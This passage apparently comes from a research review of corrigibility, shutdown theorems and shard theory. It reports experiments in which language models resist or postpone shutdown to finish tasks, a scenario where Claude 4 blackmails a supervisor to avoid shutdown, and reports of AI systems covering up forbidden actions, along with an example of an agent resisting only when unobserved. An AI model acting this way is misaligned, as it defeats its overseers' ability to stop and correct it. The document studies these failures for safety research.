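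Christiano replied that we can ask what the AI is trying to do. If it says it is trying to make him believe something, he can object, and a corrigible AI will stop. If it conceals this, he can ask further questions, and it will need an ever more elaborate set of lies to stay consistent. He thinks the distinction between honest answers and such lies is sharp enough for a definition.

Armstrong doubted it, because people can mislead with true statements. An AI that was steering the billionaire could truthfully say it was helping him write his will to the best of his abilities. Another commenter raised a harder case, in which the AI openly offers arguments for a moral view and answers every question honestly, but overrates some kinds of argument. The user could end up believing something false even though the AI never tried to manipulate anyone.

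There is no basin of attraction if the AI is corrigible to the user as she was before the conversation, because nothing pulls her back to her earlier view. If the AI is instead corrigible to her current self, the basin moves whenever the AI changes her mind. Christiano chose the current user and said the AI should influence her values only in the way she wants. He treated the remaining risk of moral error as a separate and less urgent problem.

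Wei Dai turned this into a dilemma in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). An overseer and a corrigible AI together form an agent, and its values may be a distorted version of what the overseer would want on reflection. For example, she might give too much weight to a current ideology, or reward her advisers for agreeing with her. We seem to need a basin of attraction around human values as well to conclude that the pair will end up with good values. But if that basin exists, an AI that learns human values directly could also start with mistakes and improve, which would weaken Christiano's reason for preferring corrigibility.

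One commenter guessed that both basins exist for people who are careful enough, and that both are wide in some directions and narrow in others. Another argued that a corrigible AI at least avoids locking in its first guess about human values. Dai answered that an overseer with bad habits of thought could lock in her own mistakes, and that people might spot such habits more easily by inspecting what a value-learning AI had learned.

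Dai's dilemma doesn't remove the main advantage of a corrigible AI, which is that people can still switch it off or change it when they discover they made a mistake. But they won't do either if they don't recognise the mistake, for example because the AI has persuaded them that there isn't one.

### What Harms withdrew

Harms tried to formalize corrigibility with a formula that measured the principal's power by how much better things turn out, according to some set of values, when the principal acts on those values rather than others. He withdrew the formula in November 2025, and his overview of CAST now carries a note that the formalism "failed catastrophically".

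To see the flaw, suppose that actions always reveal the values behind them and that the AI can bring about any outcome it likes. Let *f*(*w*, *u*) be the outcome it brings about when the principal's values are *w* and his action expresses *u*. Draw two possible sets of values, *v* and *v*′, independently from a fixed distribution Q. The power that the AI maximizes is then

power = E[*v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*)) − *v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*′))].

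Both terms use *v* to judge the outcome, but the principal's action expresses *v* in the first term and his own values *v*′ in the subtracted term. Harms expected the first term to reward the AI for doing what the principal asks through his action. The subtracted term was only supposed to set a baseline for having no power.

But the AI can also raise the total by making the subtracted term as low as possible. Suppose the principal likes either tea or coffee, with equal probability. He values the drink he likes at 1, the other at 0, and the ruin of the world at −10. An obedient AI serves whatever he asks for. If *v* and *v*′ are the same, the two terms cancel. If they differ, the total is 1 − 0 = 1, so the obedient AI's average score is 0.5.

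A second AI serves the requested drink if the request doesn't match the principal's real taste, and ruins the world if it does. When *v* and *v*′ are the same, the terms still cancel, so ruining the world doesn't lower the score. When they differ, the difference is 1 − (−10) = 11, and the average is 5.5. The second AI therefore scores higher than the first. In real life people usually ask for what they want, so the second AI would usually ruin the world.

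Dropping the subtracted term fixes this example, because the obedient AI then scores 1 and the other scores −4.5. But Harms found that under the shorter formula, an AI given an ambiguous request may do whatever would suit most of the values the principal might have, such as gathering power until the principal clarifies the request. He recommended discarding the formalism.

Another part of his measure was meant to discourage manipulation by keeping the principal's values close to what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms had already conceded that this was inadequate. It would stop the AI from protecting the principal against manipulation by others, even if he asked it to, and it might stop the AI from teaching him philosophy. Armstrong's problem arises here too, since a formula has to distinguish manipulation from changes of mind that people welcome.

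Harms also came to think the basin metaphor had misled people, and he credits Gillen with convincing him. "Close to corrigible" describes how an agent behaves, but training changes a network's parameters. A small change in the parameters can alter behaviour greatly, and a slight improvement in behaviour may require very different parameters. Suppose no network with a certain architecture can be fully corrigible, although some come very close. Judged by behaviour, these networks are almost at the bottom of the basin. To go any further, the developers would have to build an almost entirely new network, which might not start out nearly corrigible.

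Harms's plan included large redesigns of this sort, so the problem matters more for him than for someone who made only small adjustments. Gradual training might still improve corrigibility, but Harms now regards that as a substantial further assumption. He has also accepted Gillen's main point, and expects tests to stop revealing faults long before an agent is robustly corrigible. A mechanic who stops an engine from coughing can drive the car to check whether he has repaired it, but developers can't safely test a very powerful AI this way.

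Harms still defends corrigibility as the right target. He thinks it is simpler than human values, so developers have less to convey correctly, and that mixing it with other goals risks losing it. He also thinks people are more likely to recover from a near miss at corrigibility than at goodness. A reader who reviewed the proposal argued that the basin metaphor exaggerates a real advantage, and blamed the lack of useful test results on current training methods, not on the target. But Harms now sees little hope of reaching the target by trial and error unless developers first have a good theory of how minds work, which they could use to decide what to test for. He thinks people would almost certainly be wiser not to build such a machine until they have more skill.

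## Shutdown compliance as a learned conditional response

Perfect corrigibility may be out of reach for now, but switching a machine off only requires that it stop when asked. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad argues that the shutdown theorems give little reason to think this is hard to achieve. He gives the example of his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it on command. The dog prefers eating the thing to leaving it until Thorstad tells him to drop it, and then he prefers dropping it.

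Thornley's First Theorem is about an agent that compares being on with being off when no one has made a request. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may request a shutdown. The agent then decides whether to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, cause it to be pressed, or leave it alone. He argues that a request changes both the agent's beliefs about continuing to operate and the histories it compares.

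### What a request changes

A shutdown request is evidence that carrying on may do harm. In the button example with a shutdown payoff of 5, carrying on is worth 10, so the agent gives up 1 unit of utility to prevent a press. Suppose a request makes the agent think carrying on has a probability *c* of causing a catastrophe, which it values at −100. Carrying on is then worth 10 − 110*c*.

If *c* is below 2.5%, the agent still prevents the button press. If *c* is between 2.5% and about 4.8%, it neither prevents nor causes a press. If *c* is higher, it gives up utility to cause a press. Thorstad doesn't count this as a fault in an agent that is about to do something catastrophic.

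The request works here much as a press does in the off-switch game, and it similarly depends on the agent believing the warning and regarding the catastrophe as bad. An agent that only wants to discover facts, and could go on discovering them after a catastrophe, has no reason to stop. The request is also evidence that a press is more likely, which makes preventing one more valuable to the agent. If the chance of a press under the default action rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the agent prevents it whenever *c* is below about 3.5%.

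The change in histories doesn't depend on how dangerous the agent believes itself to be. After a request, preventing the press means disobeying someone. An agent that cares about human preferences will rank a history in which it was asked to stop and interfered below an otherwise identical one in which it left the button alone. It therefore violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, and the First Theorem no longer applies to it. In the button example, preventing the press is worth 1.1 more than leaving the button alone, so an aversion to disobedience greater than 1.1 is enough to make the agent leave it alone.

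However, an aversion to disobeying requests has no effect until someone makes a request. A dog that always obeys "drop it" may still learn to eat things behind a bush. Similarly, an agent that cares only about obeying requests has a reason to hide its mistakes so that nobody asks it to stop. Thorstad's statement of the problem requires agents not to prevent shutdown requests, so he needs an agent that cares about what people would want as well as what they have said.

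### How far the aversion would extend

Thornley had already considered training agents to be averse to manipulating the shutdown button, but doubted that developers could be sure the aversion was general and strong enough. There seems to be no simple formula for what counts as manipulation, so an agent might well learn to avoid only the methods that developers trained against. The aversion might also be too weak, as when a dog drops every stick but refuses to drop a steak. Thornley concludes that this kind of training is at most part of the solution.

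Thorstad replies that developers need to train this specific aversion only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore people who ask it to stop. Thornley argues that it would be hard to build agents that always do what people want. But Thorstad thinks such imperfect agents are very different from one that continues towards a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him. Anyone who uses the theorem to support fears of catastrophe must therefore argue that advanced agents will badly misunderstand human preferences or hardly care about them.

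Thorstad and Thornley are partly answering different questions. Thorstad asks whether the theorem gives us reason to expect agents to resist shutdown in a catastrophe, and he seems right that it doesn't unless we assume something about what the agents care about. Thornley asks what could make developers confident that an agent won't resist, and good behaviour in training isn't enough. Both questions now depend mostly on whether a response learned in some situations generalizes to others, including those where obeying means giving up a lot.

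Developers who train agents to be neutral about shutdown must decide how much performance to sacrifice for safety. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between histories of different lengths. The agents still prefer more coins to fewer when the length is the same, so their preferences are incomplete. Thorstad illustrates the lost performance with a game that lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, whereas a fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins it could collect in the extra steps.

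Thorstad thinks this is a lot to give up before anyone has shown that agents would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The neutral agent does have an advantage over an agent that merely obeys requests, because it has no preference for running longer that would give it a reason to prevent the request from being made.

### Models that expect to be shut down

Experiments have measured how readily language models continue a task after a shutdown warning and how much an instruction can change this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Each model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it was warned that the next use of the command would trigger a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The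 three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

Thorstad compares the models to his dog before the command, because nobody had told them to allow the shutdown. With an instruction to comply in the user's prompt, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction was to comply even if this interrupted the task, and to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

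Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) ran a similar experiment with a stricter measure. A model complied only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs without an instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when the prompt told it to allow a shutdown. It complied every time when the prompt also explained that shutdown took priority over the maths and that it should keep running the command.

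OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, run 500 times each with the clearer instructions, also complied every time. All three models still complied when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. Even without the clearer instructions, they complied every time if the shutdown request came after they had submitted their answers.

These results are evidence against the models having a strong wish to survive, but the shutdown theorems don't assume such a wish. The models seem to have resisted because they had a task to finish, which is also why Russell's robot would avoid being switched off before it fetched the coffee. A clear instruction can outweigh that reason without removing it. The instruction may also cover only the kind of interference that the prompt describes, and no user could list every kind.

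On the other hand, instructions easily changed the models' behaviour, which supports Thorstad's view that a request matters. He also notes that Schlatter and colleagues tested a single task in which resisting did no significant harm, and that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4. Their results are limited evidence about what a model would do if continuing might cause a catastrophe.

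### Requests in the middle of a task

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested a wider range of tasks and requests. The team, which includes Thornley, cut off recordings of AI agents at work at random points, inserted a shutdown request into each, and observed how a model responded. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or ask for the request's digital signature to be checked to see whether it came from the trusted operator. Carrying on with the task also counted as non-compliance.

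They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions each from SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with coding agents). They used six versions of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

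An agent shouldn't obey every message that tells it to stop, since an attacker could put one in a file. Biyani and colleagues therefore also ran tests without the signature check, and planted shutdown requests in data the agents read during their tasks. Stopping in response to a planted request counted as a mistake. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without signature check | Stops for planted requests, out of 32 |
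|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Gemini stopped for most of the planted requests, although it might look like one of the safest models if we counted only genuine requests without a signature check. Fable 5 failed to comply with 23% of the genuine requests when it couldn't check them, but complied with all of them when it could. This suggests that much of its apparent resistance was caution about who was asking. A useful disposition to accept shutdown therefore has to depend on the source of the request as well as its content.

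The signature check didn't prevent every failure. On SWE-chat, about 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it hadn't yet submitted a finished repair. It also misread a warning about its computing budget as a reason to apply the fix quickly, although the warning was an instruction to stop at once.

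### When obeying gets harder

Some of these failures fit the shutdown theorems' account of why agents resist. On all three collections, the models complied most often when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes. This message removes the reason to continue, so an agent can stop without caring about obedience. On SWE-chat, non-compliance was 0.3% after a cancellation but 2.7% after a plain order to stop, and Qwen's rate for plain orders was 18.2%.

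Non-compliance may also rise as an agent gets closer to finishing. On SWE-bench, it rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end, and DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. More responses near the end also claimed that the work was almost done. This is Thornley's worry about strength on a small scale, because an agent may obey while it has little to lose but carry on when it is close to the result.

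But this pattern did not appear on Terminal-Bench, where Qwen's non-compliance fell from 21.6% for requests near the start to 2.9% for requests near the end. Its outputs were also less likely to describe later requests as suspicious. On SWE-chat, the overall rate hardly changed with the request's position. The tendency to finish the job is therefore only one of several causes, and its effect depends on the model and the setting.

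The models' explanations also support this conclusion. Biyani and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons given in non-compliant responses. On SWE-chat, models prioritized the task in 26% of these responses and called the request suspicious in 21%. On SWE-bench, more than half of the responses gave no reason. A model's stated reason may also differ from what caused its behaviour, so these figures can't show how many models would resist if they trusted the request completely.

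Biyani and colleagues also checked how easily an observer could recognize the tests. After the shutdown request, two language models gave the SWE-chat transcripts an average score of 0.79 for looking like an evaluation, close to the 0.81 they gave a separate set of transcripts from real use. The two benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher. SWE-chat is therefore the most realistic of the three, and its rate of non-compliance fell between those of the two benchmarks. The collections used different interfaces and scoring rules, so this comparison can't show whether models comply more when they recognize a test.

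The most important limitation is that the tests always include a shutdown request. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would get a perfect score even if, outside the test, it would manipulate its operator into never making one. The tests also blocked the agents' task commands and included only the goals in the recordings. An agent that had acquired a harmful goal in training, and cared about it much more than about a software repair, might respond differently.

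### Training that carries over

Anthropic found a failure of this preventive kind in 2025. In a fictional scenario, Claude 4 could infer from emails it read that a supervisor was having an affair and was going to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's later attempts to train this behaviour away are the closest thing to a direct test of the dispute between Thornley and Thorstad.

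In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations in which an AI with a strong goal had an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined. They then tested the model for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, even though the training situations resembled the tests.

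The explanations in the training data made a larger difference. When Kutasov and colleagues generated responses that declined and also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

They then tried conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. These involved no tools and no threat to the AI, yet they reduced misbehaviour on the tests just as much with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit than the models trained on situations like the tests. In a final editing step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This step mattered a great deal, since the misbehaviour rate was 19% without it.

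These results support both sides. Training on cases like the test can produce the narrow aversions that Thornley feared. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The blackmail test alone would have misled a developer, which is the danger Gillen warned of in repairs that teach a network to pass a test. But the advice experiment supports Thorstad's view that a system can learn something general about how to treat people and apply it in a new situation.

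It is unclear how widely this lesson applies. The experiments used fairly small or older models, and Kutasov and colleagues can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover. They also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards if other parts of training encouraged it. That matters for shutdown because training on long tasks may teach a model to value finishing them, even as other training teaches it to stop on request.

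### Writing the disposition down

Developers increasingly write long documents describing the dispositions they want their models to have. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models in September 2026. The 37-page draft focuses on human control and should guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, regards it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

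A document of this kind could include a rule that shutdown comes before any task. The rule would resemble the instruction that cut Grok 4's resistance to 2%, but it would have to work without being in the prompt.

To test whether training on such a document can work, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well, before the usual training on conversations. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. In separate experiments, the benefits of training on texts about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. So a written description can change what a model does in situations the description doesn't cover. A failure rate of 19% would be far too high for a shutdown mechanism, but Kutasov and colleagues expect more text to reduce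 the blackmail rate further.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic, writing in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had found a small example of this. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour may have depended on the name.

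These findings are compatible, since some training can carry over well even if most does not. But they make it risky to infer from a model's good record that it will accept shutdown in an unfamiliar emergency. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful for predicting such failures. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly. If these methods work, they might help developers tell whether a model stopped because it was asked to or because it had nothing important left to do.

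## Shards, or learned values that depend on context

Shard theory treats dependence on context, such as Claude Sonnet 4's sensitivity to the AI's name, as a normal result of learning. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who also worked on the power-seeking theorems, proposed it in 2022 as an account of human values, and they expect something similar in trained networks. They think learning produces many separate influences on decisions, which they call shards, and that each is active only in some situations.

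A shard-based agent has no single utility function to maximize, at least at first. How long it avoids the no-go theorems depends on whether its shards later combine into one such function.

### How reinforcement produces shards

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a friendship shard, which influences him when friends are around but hardly at all when he is filling in a tax return.

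Pope and Turner illustrate how a shard forms with a baby that likes juice. At first, reward strengthens a reflex to grab juice that is in view. Then the baby happens to turn round, sees juice and drinks it, so the reward also strengthens turning round when juice is behind the baby. With repetition, the reflex comes to depend on the baby's mental picture of the room. Later the baby learns to plan, and its juice shard makes it more likely to choose plans that lead to juice. Pope and Turner call this bidding, but they think most shards are optimizers only in the sense that a thermostat is.

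Turner often uses the example of an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Suppose training rewarded it for looking after dogs in a kennel and for finding diamonds in a mine. In the kennel, its dog shard is strongly active, and it values an hour with a dog as much as 5 diamonds. In the mine, its diamond shard is stronger, and it values an hour with a dog at only half a diamond.

### Which theorems the theory is meant to avoid

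Theorems about optimal policies apply to trained agents only if training produces agents that maximize their reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that training need not produce such agents. The essay is part of *Shard Theory* (2022), a series by Pope, Turner and colleagues. A trained agent also need not want as many diamonds as possible.

A shard agent may also break premises of Thornley's shutdown theorems. If its preference between a dog and a diamond depends on what else is in view, it violates Option Set Independence. If it has no overall preference between them, it violates Completeness.

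Results about flawed proxies assume an agent that searches for whatever scores highest on a fixed measure. A dog shard instead favours plans like those that led to reward in the past. It doesn't make the agent search for a strange object that would count as the best possible dog.

A shard agent can still be unsafe. In the button example with a shutdown payoff of 5, preventing the press is worth 1.1 more than leaving the button alone. Suppose the agent has a deference shard that counts against interfering, with a strength of 3 when people are watching and 0.5 when they aren't. The agent then prevents the press only when nobody is watching, because only then is the shard's strength below 1.1.

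### The money pump

The traditional reason to expect such inconsistencies to disappear is that they waste things the agent cares about. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates this with someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He pays a penny to exchange a mushroom slice for a pineapple one, then trades that for onion and the onion for mushroom, both for free. He ends up with a mushroom slice again and a penny less.

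The dog-and-diamond agent can lose out in a similar way. Suppose it starts with 9 diamonds and 5 hours booked with dogs. In the kennel it trades 3 diamonds for another hour, and in the mine it trades an hour for 1 diamond. The table shows each bundle's value in diamonds at the agent's two rates.

| Holdings | Value at the kennel rate | Value at the mine rate |
|---|---|---|
| At the start: 9 diamonds, 5 hours | 34 | 11.5 |
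| After the kennel: 6 diamonds, 6 hours | 36 | 9 |
| After the mine: 7 diamonds, 5 hours | 32 | 9.5 |

Each trade looks good where the agent makes it, but together the trades lose the agent 2 diamonds. After four rounds, it has 1 diamond left and still has 5 hours. Its strategy is dominated, meaning that another strategy (here, refusing to trade) does better in one respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other.

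Coherence arguments generalize from cases like this to the claim that any agent that doesn't act like an expected utility maximizer is liable to follow dominated strategies. On this view, sufficiently advanced agents won't follow such strategies, so they will act like expected utility maximizers. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that a much more intelligent machine may still look coherent to people because they may be unable to spot its mistakes.

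### Thornley's objection

Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that nobody has proved the first step. He went through the results that people cite for it:

- The von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems show when expected utility can represent an agent's preferences. They don't mention dominated strategies.
- Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that lose money for certain. They restrict its beliefs but not its preferences. Cox's theorem is also only about beliefs.
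- The complete class theorem does connect undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in 2022. Thornley concentrates on completeness because Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume it.

An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. If it were indifferent, any small improvement to one option would make it prefer that option. In Thornley's example, someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may not make him prefer it. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

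The dog-and-diamond agent has such gaps if we say that it strictly prefers one bundle to another only when the first is worth more at both of its rates. 6 diamonds and 6 hours are worth more than the starting bundle at the kennel rate but less at the mine rate. Adding a diamond to the starting bundle wouldn't change this. But the final bundle is worth less than the starting one at both rates, so the agent can still trade its way to something it likes less.

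Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option strictly worse than one it turned down earlier. After the kennel trade, the agent has turned down 9 diamonds and 5 hours, so in the mine it refuses to switch to 7 diamonds and 5 hours and keeps what it has. He proves that this rule blocks every money pump for completeness without making the agent act against a strict preference. The proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

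This seems to refute the claim that a theorem forces advanced agents to be maximizers. It helps shard theory less, because in the mine the diamond shard does favour the second trade. To refuse that trade, the agent must remember what it gave up in the kennel and let that memory outweigh the active shard. An agent that follows the rule has therefore already begun to coordinate its shards, while an agent that simply follows its active shard can still lose 2 diamonds a round.

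### What an agent gains by settling on one rate

A better defence of coherence arguments appeals to missed gains rather than certain losses. Suppose the agent will be offered one of two trades, with equal probability. In one, it gives up an hour with a dog for 4 diamonds. In the other, it gives up 1 diamond for an hour with a dog.

| Offer | Gain at the kennel rate | Gain at the mine rate |
|---|---|---|
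| Give up an hour for 4 diamonds | −1 | 3.5 |
| Give up 1 diamond for an hour | 4 | −0.5 |
| Average if it accepts either offer | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each offer is a gain at one rate and a loss at the other, so an agent that accepts only offers that are gains at both rates will refuse both and gain nothing. But if it chooses a policy before it knows which offer is coming, accepting whichever one comes is better at both rates than always refusing. Thornley's rule permits this policy. An agent that follows the policy acts as if an hour with a dog were worth between 1 and 4 diamonds, wherever the agent is.

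In general, if an agent has two valuations and can randomize between policies, any policy that it can't improve on one valuation without doing worse on the other maximizes some weighted average of the two. This average is itself a utility function, so a forward-looking agent with gaps in its preferences may choose much as a utility maximizer would.

However, the argument doesn't determine the weights, such as how much the agent should care about dogs. The agent could even choose different ones for different sets of offers. The argument also requires it to commit to a policy in advance. So there is a pressure towards maximizing, as Grace argued, but no proof that the agent must maximize. That pressure still matters to designers who want to use incomplete preferences to keep an agent neutral about shutdown, because they would have to check that planning ahead doesn't make those preferences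 complete.

### Would the shards agree on a utility function?

Turner accepts that this pressure exists. He imagines the dog shard making the agent daydream about dogs while it looks for diamonds. Suppose the agent has 12 hours a day, finds a diamond an hour when it concentrates, and loses a third of its working time to daydreams. It might spend 9 hours finding 6 diamonds and have 3 hours left for dogs. If it concentrated, it could find 7 diamonds in 7 hours and have 5 hours left. An agent able to change its own habits would have reason to stop daydreaming, because it would get both more diamonds and more time with dogs.

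Wei Dai asked Turner whether the shards would eventually compromise on a utility function, or whether a coalition of them would take control. Turner replied that many kinds of shard-based minds will probably end up optimizing expected utility. But he thinks this is a mild claim, because the agent would use utility as its own measure for making trade-offs.

In an example from Yudkowsky, a hospital administrator has 100 million dollars and wants to save as many lives as he can. If he spends the money well, he will act roughly as if a life had a fixed price, perhaps 500,000 dollars, and pay for treatments that save a life for less than that. He doesn't care about the price and may never think of it.

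Turner infers that the agent would reject a utility function if its shards could foresee absurd results, such as filling half the universe with tiny dog-like objects and the other half with tiny diamonds. The agent also wouldn't spend much effort becoming consistent in situations it never expects to meet. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* quotes him as saying that the agent need not use one utility function in all contexts.

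Dai had three doubts. The shards might mistakenly choose a bad utility function, or they might choose one that suits the AI but not people. Third, competition might push AIs into becoming optimizers before they were ready, or into building more dangerous ones.

The second doubt is the most serious here. Turner compares the utility function with the agent's earlier values, so his answer is reassuring only if those values were good for people. The shutdown theorems also don't depend on why an agent has its preferences, so they apply equally to an agent that uses utility as a yardstick and one built to maximize it.

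In the button example, the agent will leave the button alone everywhere if it settles on a single strength above 1.1 for its deference shard, but will prevent the press even when others are present if it settles on one below 1.1. Becoming more consistent could therefore remove either the good behaviour or the bad.

Dai worries more broadly that nobody knows what agents without utility functions will turn themselves into, whereas maximizers tend to stay as they are. A commenter replied that this stability isn't necessarily an advantage, because an agent that reliably preserves its values also resists correction.

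### Values that absorb other values

The changes could go further than a compromise. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo (2023) describes a process in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares it to physicists coming to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. His main human example is the utilitarian, who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and ends up caring mostly about total welfare.

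Ngo describes two opposing pressures on an AI's values, one towards simplicity and the other towards conservatism, the tendency to keep existing values as they are. Training favours simple solutions, and an AI might also reason its way to simpler values. But gradient descent changes a network only a little at a time, and developers may prefer models whose motives don't shift suddenly.

Ngo worries that simplification could strengthen the wrong values. An AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value power over the world. One that values obedience and human morality might come to do what people would have wanted in some idealized setting, regardless of what they actually ask for. That could be fine, or it could lead the AI to ignore the shutdown button.

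He thinks discussions of shards have missed this possibility. A person may begin by valuing honesty for its own sake, become a utilitarian, decide that honesty is only a means, and start lying whenever it is useful. In such a change, some shards lose almost all their influence. New situations may trigger it, as when a politician thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election. Tests run before the trigger would find nothing wrong.

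A commenter objected that an agent has no reason to replace its values. If it cares about Alice and Bob, it may work to improve the whole economy for their sake, but it still values the economy only as a means to help them. Ngo replied that old values are often poorly defined. For example, someone with rules against lying and against causing harm has no way to decide what to do when the rules conflict, and a broader value provides one.

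That explains why a broader value might be useful, but an agent could settle a conflict in simpler ways. Another commenter suggested that the agent could add an exception to one of its rules, as chess experts do when they refine their sense of where a piece belongs. Dai asked why it couldn't just follow whichever value feels stronger at the time, as people do constantly.

Ngo calls the idea very speculative and describes an opposite process, in which values become narrower. If an AI that values resources is trained further where money is the only resource, it may end up valuing only money. He also doubts that an agent would simplify its values all the way to something absurd, such as filling the universe with one kind of molecule, because its earlier values would count against it. He expects early AGIs to be more conservative than people, since their networks have more room to store complicated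 values.

### Many influences with one effect

*Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that a single fixed goal is unnatural for a learned system. Evolution selected people for how many descendants they left, yet people care about friendship, play and love for their own sake. The essay argues that other products of learning will probably be similar, and concludes that they won't turn themselves into maximizers.

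But an agent can have varied influences and still behave consistently. Suppose an agent has 100 shards, and each pushes towards finishing the current task with an average strength of 0.2. Each also pushes in a direction of its own with a typical strength of 1. If these other pushes are independent, they partly cancel and add up to about 10, while the pushes towards finishing add up to 20. With 10,000 shards, the other pushes add up to about 100 and the pushes towards finishing to 2,000. The agent would then pursue its tasks almost without distraction, even though each shard pushes only weakly towards finishing them.

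A commenter on the essay made the related point that coherence can simply mean that shards stop interfering with each other. The agent would become better at getting what each shard favours without needing a utility function that covers all situations. That might be enough to make it resist shutdown, if continuing to run helps it get what most of its shards favour.

Another commenter pointed out that shard-based agents could build a maximizer without changing themselves, as a satisficer could. The essay's author replied that nobody knows how to design a competent maximizer, because people can so far produce intelligent systems only by training them. The commenter thought that putting any capable mind inside a loop that evaluates plans against a fixed goal would work, though inefficiently.

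This is hard to settle partly because shard theory is incomplete. It starts with simple rules, such as going to a nearby diamond, and ends with shards that negotiate almost like people. Critics have complained that it doesn't explain what happens in between, and Turner agrees that the gap is substantial. He decided to look for evidence before developing the theory further, and later reported finding several situational shards in a network that solves mazes.

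### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Language models offer a way to check whether preferences become more consistent as systems become more capable. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders, then fitted a model that treats the utility of each outcome as a normally distributed quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

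P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses *x* about 84% of the time.

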